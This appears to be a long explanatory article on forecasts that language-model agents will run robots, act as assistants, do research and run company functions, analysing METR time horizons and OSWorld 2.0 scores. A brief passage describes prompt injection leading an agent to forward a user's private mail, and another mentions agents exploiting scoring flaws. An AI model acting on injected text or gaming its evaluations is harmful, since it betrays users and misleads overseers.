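# Forecasts that language models will run robots, act as personal assistants, do scientific research and take over company work within five years

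## The forecasts and the four jobs they name

Since 2023, technologists, AI companies and researchers have forecast that software built on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, will do work that now requires a person, usually within about five years. The four jobs they name are controlling a robot, acting as a personal assistant, doing scientific research, and running a whole function of a company, such as customer support or software maintenance. The forecasts agree less than headlines suggest. Some are about what a system will be able to do in a test, and others are about what people will let it do with their money and machines. Readers often have to check the original wording to tell which is meant.

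### From predicting words to rebooking a flight

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and its basic training resembles autocomplete. In the procedure that *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) describes, the network takes in a text one word at a time and outputs a probability for each possible next word. The training program then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the actual next word would have received a higher probability. A model is not very useful after this stage alone. If given an instruction, it may well write more instructions, because a page of instructions tends to continue that way. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers. After that it largely follows instructions, but not reliably. Bowman noted in 2023 that a model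 would often fail at a task and then do it correctly once the user reworded the request.

Even then, the model only produces text. It cannot open a web page, and it has no memory beyond its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at one time. In *Frontier AI Ethics*, an essay on AI agents, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) explains the way around these limits. People already operate programs by writing text, so a developer can train a model to write a command wherever one would help. For a long multiplication, the model writes a call to a calculator, other software runs the calculator, and the answer goes into the text that the model reads next.

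That other piece of software is the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a recent textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as an LLM plus a harness. The harness assembles the text for the model, reads the reply, runs any tool the reply calls for, adds the result to the text and repeats these steps until the task ends.

Memory is equally simple. In 2023, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini described agents that store their observations, goals and plans in ordinary text files. In their example, a simulated town called Smallville, every agent keeps a log of what it has observed. The log soon grows too long to read in full, so the program has the model score each entry for importance and pick out the relevant ones, then uses only those to plan the next day.

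The last part is a list of permissions that specifies which actions the harness may take immediately and which need a person's approval. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest a pause before any high-stakes action, such as making a payment or sending an important email.

Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's evening flight from Hamburg to Lisbon. She types that she has to be in Lisbon by noon tomorrow and will pay up to €150 more. An agent might handle it like this:

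1. The harness builds one long text out of her request, a description of each available tool (email search, calendar, the airline's website, a payment card) and some notes from the memory file, her frequent-flyer number among them. It sends all this to the model.
2. The model writes a short plan and a first tool call, a search of her email for the booking reference. The harness runs the search and adds the email to the text.
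3. The model calls the airline's rebooking page, and the page returns an error because her surname has an accent in it. The harness adds the error message to the text like any other result. The model reads it, drops the accent and tries again.
4. Two flights come back. One costs €90 extra and lands at 11:20. The other costs nothing extra but leaves from Bremen, about an hour away by train. The model compares both with the request and with her calendar, and picks the first.
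5. Payments are on the list of actions that need consent, so the loop stops. Her phone buzzes and she taps yes.
6. The harness pays. The model reads the confirmation, enters the new time in the calendar and writes a closing message with no tool call in it, which ends the loop.

The same loop can search the scientific literature and run an experiment if it has a database of papers and a machine for running code instead of the airline's website.

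### Four jobs, three degrees of autonomy

A model can run a robot in two ways. A language model can do only the planning and call ready-made movements ("open gripper", "drive to the sink") as tools. Alternatively, engineers can train a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the movements directly. In both cases a mistake may break something.

The personal assistant is the agent of the flight example, with access to a private person's accounts and some authority to spend.

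*Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's report on how its own staff use AI, divides the researcher's job into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The scheme comes from the institute Epoch AI. OpenAI applies it to AI research, but most laboratory science would fit it too. Someone who says that AI "does research" may mean one phase or all six.

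A company function differs from the other three jobs because it is ongoing. Unlike an errand, customer support continues from week to week, with odd cases nobody foresaw and a manager who has to answer for the results. A test of whether a system can complete support tasks therefore covers only part of the job.

Each job also has three degrees of autonomy. In *assisted* work, a person does the job with the model's help, as when the traveller asks a chatbot which flights exist and books one herself. In *supervised* work, the model does the job and a person checks before the result takes effect, as when she taps yes in step 5. In *unattended* work, nobody checks each result. If payments are taken off the list of actions that need consent, the agent buys the ticket while she sleeps.

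The model is the same in all three cases and only a setting has changed, so capability (what a system can do in a test) and deployment (what people actually use it for) can differ widely. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, published in February 2026 by the company that makes Claude, gives some evidence of a gap. The longest uninterrupted runs of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, went from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, and the increase was smooth, with no jump when a better model was released. Anthropic infers that existing models could work with more autonomy than people give them. It also found that experienced users let the agent proceed without approval more often. These are the longest sessions of a single product used mainly by programmers, so the finding may not apply to other uses, such as asking an assistant to change a flight.

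The forecast that AI will do research by 2031 could refer to assisted, supervised or unattended research. AI already assists research, at least inside AI companies. By mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using models at a rate of more than $600 a day at list prices. AI also does some research under supervision. OpenAI reports that by its own measurements it now has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one intervention from a person. Unattended research by 2031 is a bold forecast. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write. For AI to do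 research unattended, the models would have to get better at choosing problems and the laboratories would have to stop checking their choices.

### What the forecasters wrote

Bill Gates, the Microsoft co-founder, published the best-known forecast about assistants on his blog on 9 November 2023. Most people saw it in the form reported by Taylor (2023) in *Bill Gates predicts everyone will have an AI-powered personal assistant*, which was that everyone would have one within five years. Gates's own post, *AI is about to completely change how you use computers*, was looser. He wrote that within five years people would no longer need different apps for different tasks. A few sentences later, he dated the assistant only "in the near future" and wrote that anyone online *will be able to have* one, which is a claim about availability. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, made the stronger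 forecast in September 2023, when he said that everybody would have an AI assistant within five years, as Taylor also reports.

Gates did not specify how autonomous the agents would be, and his examples differ. When a friend has had surgery, the agent will offer to send flowers and can then order them, so a person approves the purchase. When two old roommates want to meet, their agents agree on a time, apparently without supervision. His forecast comes due in November 2028 and is still open.

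OpenAI's forecast has a firm date, but descriptions of the system it predicts have varied. The company announced the forecast in a livestream on 28 October 2025. According to The Information, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of "more advanced AI research" by March 2028. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, interpreted the announcement as describing a system that handles entire research projects autonomously. When OpenAI restated the goal on 6 September 2026, it described an automated researcher that can work "under human supervision". Two days later, Fortune (2026) described a system that could set its own research questions. An AI that runs projects while people supervise would meet OpenAI's description but might well fall short of Fortune's.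 It is fair to judge OpenAI by its own wording, which is also the easiest to meet.

The forecasts for 2027 similarly range from claims about capability to claims about autonomous work. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* makes the more careful claim that, if the present trend holds, AI systems could in 2027 be capable of tasks that take a person weeks. The underlying measure, according to a footnote, is the length of task at which a system succeeds half the time. Anthropic also says in the essay that large gaps persist when Claude has to exercise judgement in choosing goals. The company's earlier forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 went much further. In the description examined in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI does tasks of hours, days or weeks "autonomously, in the way a smart employee would", asking for clarification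 where needed. The tasks are about as long in both forecasts, but in the earlier one somebody hands over the work and leaves the AI to do it, which is the natural reading of "company function".

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and co-author of the 2026 essay, also expects that AI systems could "in the near future" design and train their own successors without human involvement, a passage that Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) picked out. Robots enter the essay by this door. Anthropic expects that robotics "might quickly follow" once AI can improve itself. This has a condition in front of it, a "might" in the middle and no date at the end, so no event before 2031 could count against it. (The roboticist Rodney Brooks has forecast the contrary for robot hands.)

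Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who was about to join Anthropic, deliberately gave a wide range of outcomes. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) said he would not be surprised if language models could do most or all economically useful cognitive tasks better than human experts in three to five years. He would also not be surprised if in five years they had improved only in "normal" ways, becoming cheaper and somewhat better. He thinks neither extreme is likely. A range this wide is hard to refute and gives planners little to work with, but Carlini chose it because he had been wrong before. Between 2018 and 2021 he believed, and said in public talks, that language models were toys with no practical use.

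| Forecaster | Made | Claim | Due | Job | Degree of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman, reported by Taylor | September 2023 | Everybody will have an AI-powered personal assistant | September 2028 | Personal assistant | Not stated |
| Gates | 9 November 2023 | "You won’t have to use different apps for different tasks" | November 2028 | Personal assistant | Not stated; examples of supervised and unattended work |
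| Gates | 9 November 2023 | Anyone online will be able to have an AI personal assistant | "Near future" | Personal assistant | As above |
| Carlini | 13 March 2025 | Would not be surprised by AI better than experts at most cognitive tasks, nor by merely "normal" progress | March 2028 to March 2030 | All except robots | Not stated; a claim about capability |
| Anthropic, as described by Redwood Research | 2025 | AI does tasks of hours, days or weeks "in the way a smart employee would" | Early 2027 | Company function | Unattended, with questions |
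| OpenAI | 28 October 2025, restated 6 September 2026 | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | March 2028 | Researcher | Supervised |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | "In 2027, AI systems could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks" | End of 2027 | Company function, researcher | Not stated; capability at 50% success |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Robotics "might quickly follow" self-improving AI | None | Robot | Not stated |

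OpenAI and Anthropic sell the systems whose progress they forecast, which is a reason to read their wording closely. They also have better data on those systems than anyone outside the companies.

### The argument behind the dates

These forecasters share an argument with two premises, both in print by 2023. Hardly any of them derives a date from first principles.

One premise of these forecasts is that a single model can do many kinds of work. Bowman pointed out that OpenAI's first GPT could label bits of text and not much else, while GPT-3 was useful across a wide range of language tasks, though the two designs hardly differed. GPT-3 had taken about 20,000 times as much computation to train, along with more data, and its new skills were by-products of that scale rather than separately built features. If that continues, the same model could book travel and do laboratory work, and engineers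 would only have to attach the right tools. Bowman extended this reasoning to robotics. The philosopher Lazar imagined a "universal intermediary" between a person and all of their digital technology, which is roughly the assistant Gates described.

The other premise is that some firms will try to hand tasks to software because it saves them salaries. Bowman expected agents to arrive first in work with measurable outcomes, a need for flexible planning and fairly relaxed rules, such as software engineering and business strategy. His guess about software engineering has held up very well. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. His criteria also suggest that AI research should come early among the four jobs, since much of it is programming with measurable results. Personal assistants and robots should come later, because errands such as choosing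 a restaurant are harder to score and machinery that moves around people is subject to stricter rules than software.

Both premises are sound, but neither yields a date. Developers can use scaling laws to predict a larger model's average error at guessing text, but not when a particular skill will appear. Bowman compared a laboratory that pays for a larger model to the buyer of a "mystery box". The argument from generality therefore makes it likely that many skills will improve by 2028, but much less certain that rebooking flights will be one of them.

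Incentives can also fade, as Carlini illustrates with the American space programme. NASA's funding grew tenfold in the three years after 1958 and fourfold in the next four, and anyone extrapolating from that would have expected a base on the moon. Within five more years, its share of federal spending had halved. The parallel is loose, because moon landings earned nothing directly, whereas companies pay for language models. But it does show that a few years of steep growth in spending are a poor guide to the years after.

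Even if funding continues and models gain the skills, the argument supports only the conclusion that a model can be connected to the airline's website, the laboratory and the robot arm. The boldest forecasts also depend on the separate claim that people can trust the model to use them unsupervised.

Suppose a traveller values the attention it takes to check the agent's choice at €1, and a wrong ticket costs her €300. If her check would catch every mistake, she is better off skipping it only when the agent gets fewer than one errand in 300 wrong. If an errand has twelve steps, and each goes right 98% of the time independently of the others, the whole errand goes right with probability 0.98¹², or about 78%. To get 299 errands in 300 right, each step would have to succeed about 99.97% of the time. Real agents do better than this simple model implies, because they can retry after an error. But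 a retry depends on an error message, and booking a valid ticket from the wrong airport doesn't produce one.

Some jobs need more checking than others. Firms can check code less where automatic tests catch most mistakes before they do any harm. A robot handling a pan of hot oil needs closer checking because its mistakes can injure someone before anyone catches them.

Agents can also fail in worse ways than by making independent slips. Bowman expected agents to get themselves into unfamiliar situations, where their developers are least able to predict their behaviour. Lazar worried about prompt injection, in which somebody plants text in a web page or an email and the agent treats it as an instruction from its user. This can happen because models do not cleanly separate commands from data. A line hidden on a fake airline page could cause the traveller's agent to forward her private mail to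 a stranger, and the more tools she has connected, the more harm such a line can do. She can insist on approving every action, but then, as Lazar observed, she loses much of the benefit of having an agent.

In 2024 Lazar judged that language models were not yet competent enough to run without supervision where the stakes are high, but expected that to change in the near to medium term. How far it has changed depends on how often the models make errors. Only one forecast in the table, Anthropic's for 2027, includes a success rate, which is 50%.

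## Projecting measured trends five years ahead

The 50% in Anthropic's forecast comes from a measure called the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

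### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, to complete each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if successful attempts take 40, 60 and 90 minutes, it counts as a 60-minute task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

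An agent then attempts the same tasks. METR's page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes six runs per task, or about a thousand in all. Software scores each run, and reviewers check suspicious runs to see whether the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

The last step is a curve for each model. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve predicts success from the logarithm of the human time, so the step from one minute to two counts as much as the step from eight hours to sixteen. In symbols:

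p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β)

Here t is the human time, p is the chance of success, and T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals T₅₀, p is one half. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. Anthropic's 45-minute figure for Claude Code sessions, by contrast, is running time. METR's tasks come with little background, so the 12 hours is closer to what a new hire would need. Someone who already knew the project might need much less.

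### The 2026 figures

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, GPT-5 about three and a half hours, and Claude Opus 4.5 five hours and 20 minutes. METR corrected an error in its curve fitting in March, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file as of October, lists Opus 4.5 at 4.9 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February with about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take that figure literally, and gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

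The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks left that the model failed, and it needs such tasks to find the length at which a model fails half the time. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Since May, METR's page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set.

METR published a longer set of tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so METR has not checked all of its extended scale.

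### Seven months, four months or 89 days

The measured growth rate depends on the start date and the choice of tasks. In METR's January figures, the time horizon doubles every 196 days when measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. After METR added 73 tasks and dropped 15, its estimate of the growth rate since 2023 rose by 20%, because the estimates for GPT-4 fell and those for the newest models rose.

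Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a more basic problem with the scale. He recalculated the horizons of 26 systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks barely get harder for AI as they get longer. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, so the trend since 2024 includes this easy stretch. The 89-day doubling time therefore looks too short for projecting the coming years.

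I would still not expect a return to seven months on that ground alone.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 about a year apart, both after the easier part of the trend. Between the two models, the time horizon rose from one hour to about twelve hours, doubling every three to four months.

The human completion times are another weak point. METR averages the successful attempts, ignores the failed ones and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty included. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, because making every human time too long by the same factor lengthens every horizon by that factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. An error that grows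 with task length would change the doubling time. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, for instance, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

Cotra had to choose between the rates when she forecast, on 14 January 2026, that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The long-run rate gave somewhat less than 20, and she added a little in case progress had sped up. Opus 4.6 got halfway to 24 hours within weeks. If the estimate of a working week for GPT-6 Astra is right, the year will end near her 80th percentile, which was 40 hours. So far in 2026, growth in horizons has been closer to a doubling every four months than every seven, at least for software.

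### Five years of doublings

Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every four months gives 15 doublings in five years, which brings the figure to about 390,000 hours (12 × 2¹⁵). That is nearly 200 working years at 2,000 hours a year. Doubling every seven months gives only 8.6 doublings and about 4,600 hours, or 2.3 working years.

| Doubling time | Start of METR's count | 50% horizon in February 2031 | Date of a one-month horizon | Date of a one-year horizon |
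|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2024 | 18 million hours (9,000 working years) | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | 2023 (131 days, rounded) | 390,000 hours (about 200 working years) | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | 2019 | 4,600 hours (2.3 working years) | April 2028 | May 2030 |

The larger horizons in the table have little meaning. Nobody can time a person on a task that takes 200 working years. METR also counts work as one task only if it cannot easily be split among many people, and a project of that size is normally done by an organisation.

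The dates are more useful, and they differ less. Both of the slower trends reach a horizon of one working year before February 2031. A forecast that requires only 50% success on year-long software tasks within five years therefore doesn't depend on which of these doubling times is used, provided the growth continues.

Forecasts for nearer dates are more sensitive to the assumed doubling time. OpenAI's automated researcher is due in March 2028. By then the horizon would be about five and a half working months if it doubles every four months, and three and a half weeks if it doubles every seven. Anthropic's forecast that models will do tasks that take a person weeks would come true by the end of 2027 even on the slower trend, which gives a horizon of nearly three weeks by then.

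The starting point is also uncertain. Its range, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers 3.6 doublings, so the projected dates could shift by more than a year in total if the doubling time is four months, and by about two years if it is seven.

### From half the time to nearly always

Few people would hand an agent their credit card at 50% success. The traveller with the cancelled flight could afford one wrong ticket in 300. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model for converting one success rate into another. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, much as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in every minute:

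p(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

A model succeeds half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, T₅₀, and a quarter of the time on tasks twice as long. The task length at which it succeeds with probability p is t = T₅₀ × log₂(1/p). For a 12-hour horizon, that length is 3.9 hours at 80% success and about 10 minutes at 99%.

The model, which assumes a constant failure rate, overestimates the length of tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time. On its older set of tasks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, where the model predicts 93 minutes. The gap is smaller for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's results for it as 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% and 25 minutes for 80%, where the model predicts 44 minutes. The idea behind the model is still plausible, since METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents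 often seem to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with single steps.

METR's account of GPT-5 suggests that this is partly because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model will therefore fail some short tasks every time, which lowers its 80% horizon. A user who can tell in advance which tasks are in the reliable third can delegate them with much better odds than 50%, but trying again will not help with the third that GPT-5 always fails.

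Models would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about 14 months after they reach 50% if time horizons double every four months, or about two years after if they double every seven. These estimates are based on Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon is nearly 11 times its 80% horizon, a gap of 3.4 doublings. They assume the gap stays about the same, since METR finds that the two horizons grow at very similar rates and expects the same at higher reliability levels.

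The date when agents will make only one error in 300 depends heavily on how their success rate falls as tasks get longer. The estimates here assume that rebooking a flight takes a person 20 minutes and that errands behave like METR's software tasks. If the chance of failure is constant throughout a task, an agent gets 299 in 300 rebookings right once its 50% horizon reaches 69 hours. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon reaches that length in December 2026 if it doubles every four months, or in July 2027 if it doubles every seven. If the success rate instead follows a logistic curve drawn through Opus 4.5's two figures, the horizon has to reach about 5,700 hours, which happens in January 2029 or April 2031 at the same doubling rates. Suleyman's and Gates's five years end in the autumn of 2028, after the first pair of dates and before the second.

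Neither curve is very reliable at 99% success. For Opus 4.5, a constant failure rate implies a horizon of about four minutes at that level, while the logistic curve implies seven seconds. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. Broken tasks, which no model can pass, also flatten the logistic curve, so the later pair of dates is probably too pessimistic.

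### Whether the trend carries over to other work

The assumption that errands behave like software tasks may not hold. In its first announcement, in March 2025, METR noted that models could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance, although their time horizon on software tasks was already about an hour.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon measure to other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. METR found similar exponential trends, but the horizons themselves differed widely. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The evidence is weaker than for software, because many of the benchmarks had less robust data and METR had to use a method that requires less detail.

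If horizons in other fields double as fast as in software but are shorter, those fields follow software after a fixed delay. A field with a horizon 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, which is a little over two years if horizons double every four months and nearly four years if they double every seven. But if the field also improves more slowly, the gap widens every year, and the software trend cannot be used to predict when the field will catch up to a given level. METR's comparison favours the fixed delay, but its data are not good enough to rule out a widening gap, a possibility that matters most for robots.

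There is reason to expect slower progress on tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and software rewards correct solutions. This method is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to show.

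METR's November update included a few tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models did improve on the design task, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5. But two grades a year apart are not enough to estimate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

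Models also do worse on ordinary work inside AI companies than on the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google, 41 times shorter than benchmark scores would suggest, and at 16 minutes at OpenAI after an upward adjustment, 33 times shorter. OpenAI reports, however, that success on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October.

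### What could slow the trend

Much of developers' progress has come from using more computing power, which requires money, chips and electricity. If, for example, continuing the trend takes three times as much computing power each year, it will take 243 times as much after five years. The trend will then continue only if the supply grows that fast or better algorithms make up the difference.

Part of the recent growth may be especially hard to repeat because developers have been moving a rising share of their computing into reinforcement learning. While that share is small, the computing used for reinforcement learning can grow much faster than the total. Once the share is large, it can grow only about as fast as the total, and the horizon may go back to doubling more slowly.

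METR looked for limits of this kind at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months. That covers only one year of a five-year forecast, and METR has little confidence in the conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work.

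Even if progress stopped completely at the end of those 12 months, in November 2027, models would be well ahead of where they are now. On the four-month trend, the 50% horizon would by then be about 11 working weeks. If the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons were the same as for Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon would be about one week. That could allow much more supervised software work, but rare errors would still be a problem for unattended work.

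### AI that speeds up its own development

The case for faster growth rests on a feedback loop in which AI systems help build their successors, the successors help more, and each generation takes less time than the one before. If AI doubles the pace of research once and adds no further speedup, doublings come twice as fast but do not keep getting faster. The pace keeps rising only if the help from each generation grows by more than the difficulty of the next improvement.

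METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct outside look at whether AI development has begun to accelerate. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They estimated that its models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, improvement was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

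METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though Infobae notes that this number is very uncertain. If it means 80% of the added speed, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that AI's contribution has grown over time, as the loop requires. But people still run the research and use the models mostly as assistants.

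In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure, estimating that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, but both figures could be right. If AI makes half of a project 12 times faster and does not speed up the other half, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster. Further gains then depend almost entirely on that second half.

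There are good reasons to doubt that the factor of two applies to the whole field. METR points out that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the factor. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. That is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, since a company can also spend on staff, data and experiments.

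The evidence also depends on models that the public cannot use. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could instead be read as showing one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading hard to sustain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who is among the more alarmed, as calling for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

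If the four-month doubling time fell to two months from September 2026, a horizon of one working year would arrive around August 2027 instead of July 2028. This calculation probably counts some of the acceleration twice, because the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's latest figures already includes whatever part of the acceleration had reached public models.

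## Tests on computer errands and office work

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks, the kind of work language models do best. Other groups test models on work closer to that of a personal assistant or office worker, such as filing an expense claim or answering a customer. Models do worse on most of these tests, though their scores are rising fast. The scores are easy to misread because the same model can get 21% or 55% on the same test, depending on how the testers count.

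### Two ways to score an expense claim

The most detailed of these tests is *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong built with outside collaborators. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. The agent sees screenshots of a real desktop and can click, type or run code. XLANG Lab hosts its own versions of 31 websites, including an email service and a bank, so that every agent sees the same pages.

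In one task, the agent has to file a travel expense claim. It reads the rules in a PDF, fills in an old-fashioned web form, finds the receipts in an email account and matches them to charges at the bank. Some of the employee's details appear only in an earlier report. While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The documents also contain an inconsistency that only the user can clear up, so the agent has to ask. (Another language model plays the user.)

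Afterwards, software checks the state of the computer against a list of checkpoints, 27 per task on average. A language model judges what software cannot, such as whether an email is appropriate. Its judgements make up about 12% of the total score.

There are two ways to turn the checkpoints into one number. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that practise in unfamiliar software, gives the formulas, where sᵢ is the score on task i, from 0 to 1, and N is the number of tasks:

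Partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

If an agent scores 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 on four tasks, its partial score is 72.5% and its binary score is 25%. The partial score helps developers, who need to see progress even when a model finishes almost nothing. The binary score is closer to what a user gets from unattended work, since an accounts department will return a claim with the wrong receipt even if everything else is right. For supervised work, what the user gets is somewhere between the two scores, because a person can fix a claim that is 90% right but first has to find the mistake.

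### From 20.6% to 72.6%

When the test came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 20.6%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6%. Together, the two scores suggest that the success rate more than tripled in three months.

The scores of 20.6% and 72.6% are not directly comparable, because the first is binary and the second is partial. Opus 4.8 already had a partial score of 54.8% in June, so the change of scoring rule alone accounts for 34 of the 52 points between them.

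Some of the other 18 points may come from the choice of tasks. OpenAI used only the 82 tasks in the August release that run without internet access. Steel, which keeps a list of published results, warns that this release changed both tasks and grading. The effect looks small, since the older GPT-5.6 Sol gets 65.7% on OpenAI's set and 62.7% on the leaderboard in *OSWorld 2.0* from Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the test. Real progress on partial credit between June and September was therefore probably about 15 points.

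| Model | Binary score | Partial score | Tasks | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release | XLANG Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Release not stated | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Release not stated | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, second entry | 44.3% | 77.7% | Release not stated | Listed by Snorkel AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | 72.6% | August release, 82 offline tasks | OpenAI |
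| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release, with modified tasks and grading | Anthropic, according to Steel |

A model with a higher partial score can finish fewer tasks. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, one setting of Opus 5 has a partial score of 73.1% and finishes 33.3% of tasks, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 has a partial score of 69.6% and finishes 39.3%.

The best binary score as of November is uncertain because the leaderboard has two entries for Opus 5 at its highest setting, 44.33% and 31.43%. Missing tasks may explain part of the gap. The higher score matches 43 finished tasks out of 97, and no whole number of tasks out of the full 108 would produce it. The lower score matches 33 out of 105. Counting the missing tasks as failures would change the scores to 40% and 31%, which leaves most of the gap. Either way, the best models now finish a third or more of these errands, up from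 a fifth in June.

Opus 4.8 used about $72 of computing per task attempted. It finished about a fifth of the tasks, so each finished task cost roughly $350, and someone would still have to check which ones were finished. Simular, another company that helped build the test, reports a 28% completion rate at $15.70 per task attempted, or about $56 per finished task, which is close to the cost of 1.6 hours of office work.

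### How agents fail on long errands

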